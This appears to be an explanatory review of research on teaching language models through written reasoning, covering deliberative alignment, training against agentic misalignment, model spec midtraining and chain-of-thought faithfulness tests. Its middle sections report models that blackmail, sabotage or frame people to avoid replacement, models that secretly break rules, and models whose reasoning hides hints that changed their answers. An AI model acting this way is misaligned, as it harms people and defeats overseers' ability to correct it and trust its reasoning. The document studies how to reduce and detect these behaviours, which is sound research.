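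1. A model receives a user's request together with the relevant safety policy. It writes a chain of thought about how the policy applies, and then an answer.
2. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and the developers keep the good ones.
3. The developers remove the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the request, the chain of thought and the answer. The model has to learn to recall the policy by itself.
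4. Reinforcement learning then rewards good answers, again with a judge that can read the policy.

OpenAI used the method for its early reasoning models and reported that the models refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, adapted the method to discourage models from secretly breaking rules. This made the secret rule-breaking much rarer but didn't eliminate it.

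The chain of thought in deliberative alignment resembles the written steps for the detergent advice, since both apply a general norm to a particular case to reach a verdict. But OpenAI's policy writers chose the norm in advance, so there is no unstated human inference that the chain could misrepresent.

### Teaching Claude why

Anthropic has compared different amounts of reasoning more directly. In 2025 it published fictional scenarios in which AI models from several companies sometimes did serious harm to reach a goal or avoid being replaced, behavior it calls agentic misalignment. For example, a model working as a company's email agent might discover an engineer's affair and use it to blackmail him.

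In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce such behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three tests that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate across the three tests.

| Additional training data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
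| An AI behaves well in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with fuller ethical reasoning | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set with fuller reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

For the third row, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the training examples, such as thinking carefully about its role and being open about its uncertainty. They removed these instructions before training. The AI behaved well in every example in both sets, so the correct action alone can't explain the difference between 15 and 3 percent. The number of examples can't explain it either, since the results were similar when every set had 8,000 transcripts.

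This only partly compares verdicts with reasons, though, because responses written without the extra instructions can also include reasons. In one such sample, the AI refuses to sabotage a rival system and adds that doing so would compromise its integrity. In a sample written with the instructions, the AI goes through its obligations, calls the measure used to judge it inadequate, and decides to raise the problem through proper channels. The second response has more reasoning, but it also shows the AI what it can do instead, which may matter too.

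The advice data are more surprising because the AI in them faces no temptation. In one conversation, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automatic defences should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude suggests finding out why an earlier automatic response caused a blackout, and letting the system act alone only where the effects are small and easy to reverse, but it leaves the choice of threshold to him. Training on such conversations reduced blackmail and sabotage as much as training on scenarios that resembled the test, and it took 1/28 as many tokens.

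The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. In the last step of producing it, Claude rewrote each reply with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When the researchers skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent, barely better than with no additional training. The unrevised replies were presumably also thoughtful advice with reasons, since the model had written them under instructions to follow the constitution. Adding reasons of ordinary quality to verdicts may therefore achieve little, and a dataset of moral steps could fail for that reason even if the idea behind it is right.

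The advice data also worked better outside the three tests. On an older version of Anthropic's broad automated assessment, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for avoiding misaligned behaviour. Training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resembled the test brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that received the newer training.

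Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Some of the stories describe the characters' decisions and inner lives at length, so that the model can read why they act as they do. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether these descriptions matter, because stories about kind AIs might have the same effect without them.

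These are a company's tests of its own models, using its own constitution and mostly its own measures. Kutasov and colleagues say that they can't fully explain why the methods work, that their tests might miss harmful behaviour, and that other developers may get different results. After the advice training, the model's reasoning in the blackmail scenario compares several options and rejects blackmail as a betrayal of ethical principles, but this doesn't show that the reasoning caused the decision.

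### The same examples with different reasons

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a stated reason more cleanly. They trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone might have these preferences because she likes affordable things or American things, or just because of how the cheeses taste.

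Before this fine-tuning, each copy was trained on different documents about how it was supposed to behave. One set explained the cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other by a liking for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same cheese examples. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

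Li and colleagues call the document stage model spec midtraining, since it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. The effect was weaker in models that had read the documents but hadn't learned the cheese preferences, so the examples contributed too. Bayes' rule suggests how the two might work together. Suppose that after reading the documents about affordability, a learner considers that value nine times as likely as the American one, but still thinks it most likely that it has neither. It then sees five preferences. Each is certain under either value, and has a probability of 1/2 if the learner has neither. With invented starting numbers, its beliefs change like this:

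| What explains the preferences | After the documents | After the cheese examples |
|---|---|---|
| Affordability | 9% | 70% |
| American culture | 1% | 8% |
| Neither | 90% | 22% |

The cheese examples make both values more likely but leave affordability nine times as likely as the American value, and that ratio comes entirely from the documents. The experiment is the best evidence so far that stated reasons can determine which of several rules a model learns from the same verdicts. Models don't always need stated reasons, though, since they can also infer an unstated rule from examples that fit only that rule.

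Li and colleagues then studied agentic misalignment. They wrote a specification that explains why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why good ends don't justify harmful means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. They trained two open models on 41 million tokens of documents about the specification, then fine-tuned them on ordinary conversations in which an assistant follows it.

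| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate of misbehaviour | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on replies with a chain of thought | 48% | 14% |
| Documents first, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is based on only the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment, so the result is only weak evidence about OpenAI's full method. The advantage also depended on the amount of fine-tuning data. With up to 80,000 examples, fine-tuning with a chain of thought reduced Qwen3-32B's misbehaviour to nearly zero without the documents, so the documents were most useful when examples were scarce. They were also more directly related to the test than the cheese documents were to fashion, because they discussed how an AI should feel about being replaced, and the test scenarios threatened the model with replacement.

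In a final comparison, Li and colleagues tested whether giving reasons works better than giving more detailed rules. They wrote three specifications with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many more specific rules until it was as long as the second. Both longer versions reduced misbehaviour, but the explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5-32B, this failure fell from 20 percent with the plain rules to 12 percent with the detailed rules and 2 percent with the explanations. In Qwen3-32B, the detailed rules did almost as well as the explanations, with 2 percent compared to zero.

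Li and colleagues made up these reasons rather than discovering them in anyone's mind, and they could have written others that fitted the same behaviour, as they did for the cheese. Someone explaining human verdicts can also choose among explanations that fit, but may not know which is right. If an annotator writes that brushing your teeth with detergent is wrong because it is disgusting, the model may also classify drinking from a brand-new toilet bowl as wrong, whereas it may classify that as acceptable if her reason is that detergent makes people ill.

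## Tests of whether written reasoning is used, and of when it does harm

A model trained on written moral steps will probably write similar steps, but its verdicts may not depend on them. Reading the steps can't show whether they do, because the steps would look the same either way.

Researchers can test this by changing a step and checking whether the verdict changes. *Project Ariadne* (2026) gives a formal version of the test. A model receives a question q, writes the steps s₁ to sₙ, and reaches the answer

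a = f(q, s₁, …, sₙ)

The researcher replaces step k with a contradictory step s′ₖ, and the model writes everything after it again:

a* = f(q, s₁, …, s′ₖ, s*ₖ₊₁, …, s*ₙ)

If a* is usually the same as a, the step probably contributed little. In the detergent case, the researcher could replace the sentence about illness with "this cleans the teeth and harms nobody". A model that relies on its steps should then accept the advice unless it notices the mistake, so the researcher also has to read what the model writes next.

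### Swapping in the correct moral foundations

In *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models*, a retitled version of the paper with the detergent example, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model uses its written reasoning. They let the model write its steps, stopped it just before the verdict, and replaced the moral foundations it had predicted with the ones annotators had chosen. Accuracy improved consistently, and they concluded that the model was using the foundations.

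Chen and colleagues did a similar test in the companion paper using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and its accuracy rose from 65.6 to 67.6 percent. If they used all 2,941 examples in their development set, that is a net gain of about 59 correct verdicts. A gain of this size is unlikely to be due to chance unless the swap changed more than about 900 verdicts, almost as many for the worse as for the better.

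So the effect is probably real, but it is hard to interpret. The swap can help only where the model had predicted the wrong foundations. If that was 30 percent of cases, a gain of 2 points overall is a gain of nearly 7 points in those cases. Chen and colleagues don't report the percentage. The choice of foundation also often makes no difference to the verdict. Whether the problem with detergent is care or sanctity, the answer is still "disagree", so even a model that relied completely on its steps might change few verdicts. On the other hand, a model could benefit from the correct label without reasoning about purity at all. If most replies labelled "sanctity" in the training data were bad ones, it could improve by learning that association.

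Another result from Liu, Chen and colleagues suggests that giving models the correct foundations helps little. They trained some models to judge with the correct foundations supplied and others to predict the foundations themselves. With the same 3-billion-parameter Llama, the models that predicted the foundations were more accurate (about 75 to 77 percent, compared with 71 to 74 percent). With the other two models they tested, supplying the foundations usually helped slightly.

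Inserting wrong foundations would be a stronger test. Chen and colleagues decided against inserting random ones because the annotators had marked only the most relevant foundations and a situation may involve all six, so it would be hard to say which verdict is correct after the swap. But a researcher can test whether the verdict depends on the step without knowing the correct verdict, by measuring how often the verdict changes.

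An even better test would be to change a step in a way that should reverse the verdict. If the model has written that the reply recommends detergent, the researcher can change this to say that the reply warns against it, and "disagree" should become "agree". As a control, she can reword the step without changing its meaning, which should not change the verdict.

Chen and colleagues came closer to this when they tested how their models rewrite bad replies. They swapped the harmful actions the model had identified for random ones. The rewritten replies then resembled the original harmful content more closely, with a similarity score of 0.715 instead of 0.660 (the maximum is 1). The rewriting therefore seems to depend on what the model identified as harmful, although a similarity score doesn't show whether a reply is still harmful.

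Their models write a diagnosis of what is wrong with a reply before they rewrite it. Chen and colleagues also gave these diagnoses to models that they hadn't trained for the task. One of these models corrected 88.7 percent of answers about gender with the four-step diagnoses, and 63.0 percent with diagnoses from ordinary chain-of-thought training. The diagnoses evidently contain useful information, but another model can use it even if the model that wrote them did not.

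### Planted errors and unmentioned hints

Research on chains of thought in general has found that models sometimes follow their written reasoning and sometimes ignore it. In an influential early study, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Similarly, the shoppers who chose the stockings on the right said they chose them for their quality.

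Later models also leave out such influences. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, denied seeing a hint that had changed their answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that when such models use a hint, they mention it less than 20 percent of the time. But *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning a hint. An explanation that omits one influence may still be right about the others. For example, someone who buys a car for both its safety and a discount hasn't lied if she mentions only safety.

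Jia and Mu tested directly whether answers depend on the written steps. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small open model, had answered correctly in at least three steps. They changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there.

| Questions | Accuracy without interference | Wrong answers after a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
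| Exams in many subjects (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The model followed planted errors more often on harder questions. Jia and Mu had planted wrong numbers or operations in the school mathematics problems and misleading sentences in the other questions, so they also swapped the two kinds of error. Misleading sentences in school mathematics led to wrong answers 6.5 percent of the time, and wrong numbers in the harder arithmetic problems did so 64.5 percent of the time. Difficulty therefore mattered much more than the kind of error. A small model trained to reason at length was generally less likely to follow planted errors.

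A correct answer after a planted error could mean that the model ignored its written steps or read them and found the mistake. Jia and Mu used another language model to distinguish these cases, but its judgments depended heavily on its instructions. It classified 4 percent of the continuations without a wrong answer as ignoring the error under one set of instructions, and 89 percent under another.

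If moral verdicts follow the same pattern, the written steps matter least for obvious cases like detergent, where the model would have reached the right verdict without them. The steps may still have helped during training, just as reciting "mirror, signal, manoeuvre" can help a learner driver who later no longer needs the words.

Changing the text may also exaggerate how much a model normally relies on it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave Qwen3-4B, another small model, chains of invented facts to look up. They compared editing an intermediate result in the text with leaving the text alone and replacing the model's internal activity at that step with activity recorded when the step had a different result. In both cases, they could calculate the new answer the model should give if it was using the step.

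Editing the text produced the predicted answer 88.2 percent of the time, compared with 76.9 percent for changing the internal activity. The gap was largest on the easiest items. A still smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, relied on its steps less as the chains got longer, from 68 percent of the time with two lookups to 30 percent with six. This is the opposite of what Jia and Mu found for difficulty, perhaps because a model can often answer an easy exam question from memory but cannot do this with invented facts. Neither result can be assumed to hold for moral judgment.

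*MoReBench* (2025) tests moral reasoning in language models. In one experiment, experts wrote arguments of about 500 words for each of the two possible actions in 30 moral dilemmas, and the researchers replaced a model's own chain of thought with one of these arguments. When the argument supported the action the model hadn't chosen, GPT-oss-120b changed its choice 80.7 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 92.3 percent. When it supported the model's original choice, they changed it only 2.0 and 9.6 percent of the time, respectively.

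These effects are far larger than the 2-point gain from correcting the foundations, and they show that written reasoning can determine a moral choice. But the dilemmas were meant to have two defensible answers, so a good argument could change the choice more easily than it could for detergent. The researchers also replaced the entire chain, which presumably made clear which action it favoured, so a model could follow that recommendation without using the argument for it. Changing only one premise would show whether the model uses the argument or just follows the recommendation.

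Outsiders can't easily run such tests on the leading commercial models, because their developers tend to publish only summaries of the chain of thought. Most of the detailed evidence therefore comes from open models, many of them small. The models that Liu, Chen and colleagues trained are also small, so this evidence is a better guide to their method than to today's best chatbots.

### When giving reasons makes a choice worse

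Reasons that do influence a decision can make it worse. In "Thinking Too Much" (1991), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Their ratings correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.11 on average, compared with 0.55 for students who just tasted and rated. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons for choosing university courses also made choices that agreed less with expert opinion.

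Wilson and Schooler proposed that people concentrate on reasons that are easy to put into words and then adjust their preferences to match. A student may find it easier to write that a jam is lumpy than to describe why it tastes good. Agreement with experts is a debatable standard for jam, since a student who prefers a poorly ranked one isn't making a mistake. Still, the experiments show that asking people to explain a preference can change it. An annotator who has to give a reason for every moral verdict might likewise change some verdicts to fit the reasons she can express.

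Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for similar effects in language models. They chose six kinds of task on which thinking in words can make people perform worse and tested models with and without a chain of thought. These are the results for GPT-4o on five of them:

| Task | Direct answer | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising strings of letters that follow a hidden pattern | 87.5% | 64.4% |
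| Finding the same person's face in another picture | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Spotting a logical inconsistency (one of three datasets) | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Judging water levels in tilted cups | 38% | 40% |
| Choosing the best of four flats (largest quality gaps) | 80% | 87% |

OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview got 57.7 percent of the letter-string questions right, while GPT-4o, answering directly, got 94 percent on the same questions. Most other models also did worse with a chain of thought, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not.

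Of these tasks, choosing a flat is the most like the jam experiment, because it requires weighing many features. In the original study, people who deliberated chose worse, probably because they couldn't remember all the information. The models had all the information available, and most did better when they reasoned. So verbalizing harms people's choices, but that doesn't mean it will harm a model's.

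In the remaining task, a model learned to sort ten vehicles into two groups. One feature gave the right group for only eight of them, so the model could get all ten right only by learning them individually, for instance from their number plates. GPT-4o needed about 3 rounds to do this when answering directly and 12.5 with a chain of thought. When it reasoned, it kept returning to the rule that worked for eight vehicles, even though the correct answers for all ten were in the conversation. Telling it firmly to match the number plates removed the disadvantage.

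Moral norms have exceptions too, and a model that writes down "breaking promises is wrong" might apply it too strictly. But the exceptions in the vehicle task were arbitrary, while people can often explain moral ones. A parent who breaks a promise to meet a friend for lunch because her child is injured has a reason that also covers other emergencies. Arbitrary local customs, such as which guest should sit down first, are more like the vehicles. A teacher model asked to explain these customs may invent a principle that fails elsewhere.

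Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, compared direct answers with chains of thought in 14 models on 20 datasets. The benefits of chains of thought were large mainly for mathematics and logic. On MMLU, they made almost no difference to accuracy unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign. The study tested prompting, however, and a model trained on a suitable kind of reasoning might benefit more, as Liu, Chen and colleagues report theirs did.

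Current reasoning models have changed this picture without reversing it. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that performance often improves with longer reasoning up to a point and then declines. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extra thinking helped with questions about social intentions, where the literal reading was misleading, but hurt on some others, including some about everyday physics. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* found that on questions about other people's beliefs and feelings, longer reasoning was associated with more mistakes, and limiting its length helped. The models also tended to start from one of the answer options and look for a justification. Making them reason before matching their conclusion to an option reduced this problem.

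Longer reasoning doesn't seem to make moral verdicts more stable either. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) asked four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a version of Claude, for verdicts in three different ways, without adding any morally relevant information. The verdicts often changed. They agreed 37.9 percent of the time when the reasoning included checks under all three ways of asking, and 76.2 percent of the time when it included no checks under any of them. Difficult dilemmas probably cause both more checking and less stable verdicts, so this doesn't show that checking does harm.

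### Whose reasons the model learns

Liu, Chen and colleagues gave DeepSeek, their teacher model, the verdicts it had to explain. When they asked DeepSeek to choose among the three possible verdicts itself, it matched the annotators only 46.6 percent of the time. Some mismatches may come from the unusual way this dataset defines "agree" and "disagree". Even so, DeepSeek must have written many confident explanations for verdicts it wouldn't have reached on its own.

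Every explanation also follows the same steps, from an action to its consequences to a moral foundation. This works for the detergent example, but suppose a woman says her neighbour shouldn't read his daughter's diary because the girl has a right to privacy. The scheme requires a consequence, so the teacher might write that the daughter will be upset. A model trained on this explanation could conclude that reading the diary is fine as long as the daughter never finds out, which is not what the woman meant.

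People differ in how much their verdicts depend on consequences. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) told 360 adults and children in Brazil and the United States about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with a flag. Students at elite universities mostly treated these acts as matters of convention or personal taste. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, thought them morally wrong, and their feelings about an act predicted their verdicts better than their beliefs about harm did. A teacher model that always starts with consequences would explain the students' verdicts more accurately than the others'.

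The list of foundations used by Liu, Chen and colleagues also hides disagreements. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), which compares moral verdicts in English and Chinese, uses a list that replaces fairness and liberty with equality and proportionality. Suppose one flatmate wants to split the rent equally, and another thinks the person with the biggest room should pay most. Liu, Chen and colleagues' scheme labels both views "fairness", so a model that learns only this label can't identify what the flatmates disagree about.

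Liu, Chen and colleagues narrowed the range of reasons further by keeping only samples on which all annotators agreed, which removed the cases most likely to show different ways of reasoning. About 40 percent of the remaining training examples involved care, and their models judged cases involving sanctity much less accurately.

Other teacher models might not add much variety. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified the moral explanations of 13 models by psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Nearly all belonged to the two highest stages, which appeal to social contracts and universal principles and which few people reach. The style hardly varied between dilemmas, and in some models the justification didn't fit the chosen action. MoReBench also found a preference for certain theories, with models on average reasoning better from Kant's ethics and utilitarianism than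 from the view that morality is a bargain between self-interested people.

A defender of written steps can reply that people can at least inspect and dispute them. The woman who objects to the neighbour's behaviour can read the sentence about the daughter being upset and point out that the girl's feelings aren't the main issue. She could not have spotted the misunderstanding from the word "disagree" alone. Researchers could also collect reasons from people with different views and keep several reasons for the same verdict.

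MoReBench provides some evidence that such inspection is practical. Pairs of experts checked whether models' reasoning met specific criteria, such as identifying an important consideration, and they agreed closely (0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Good arguments for opposite actions received almost the same average score, so the criteria didn't simply reward one conclusion. But 83 percent of the project's experts came from the United States, Britain or Canada, so they might all overlook an assumption that would seem strange to someone in Brazil or India.

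How useful an objection is also depends on where the mistaken reason appears. Researchers can correct a reason in the training data before a model learns from it, but correcting a sentence in a model's answer will change the verdict only if the verdict depends on that sentence.
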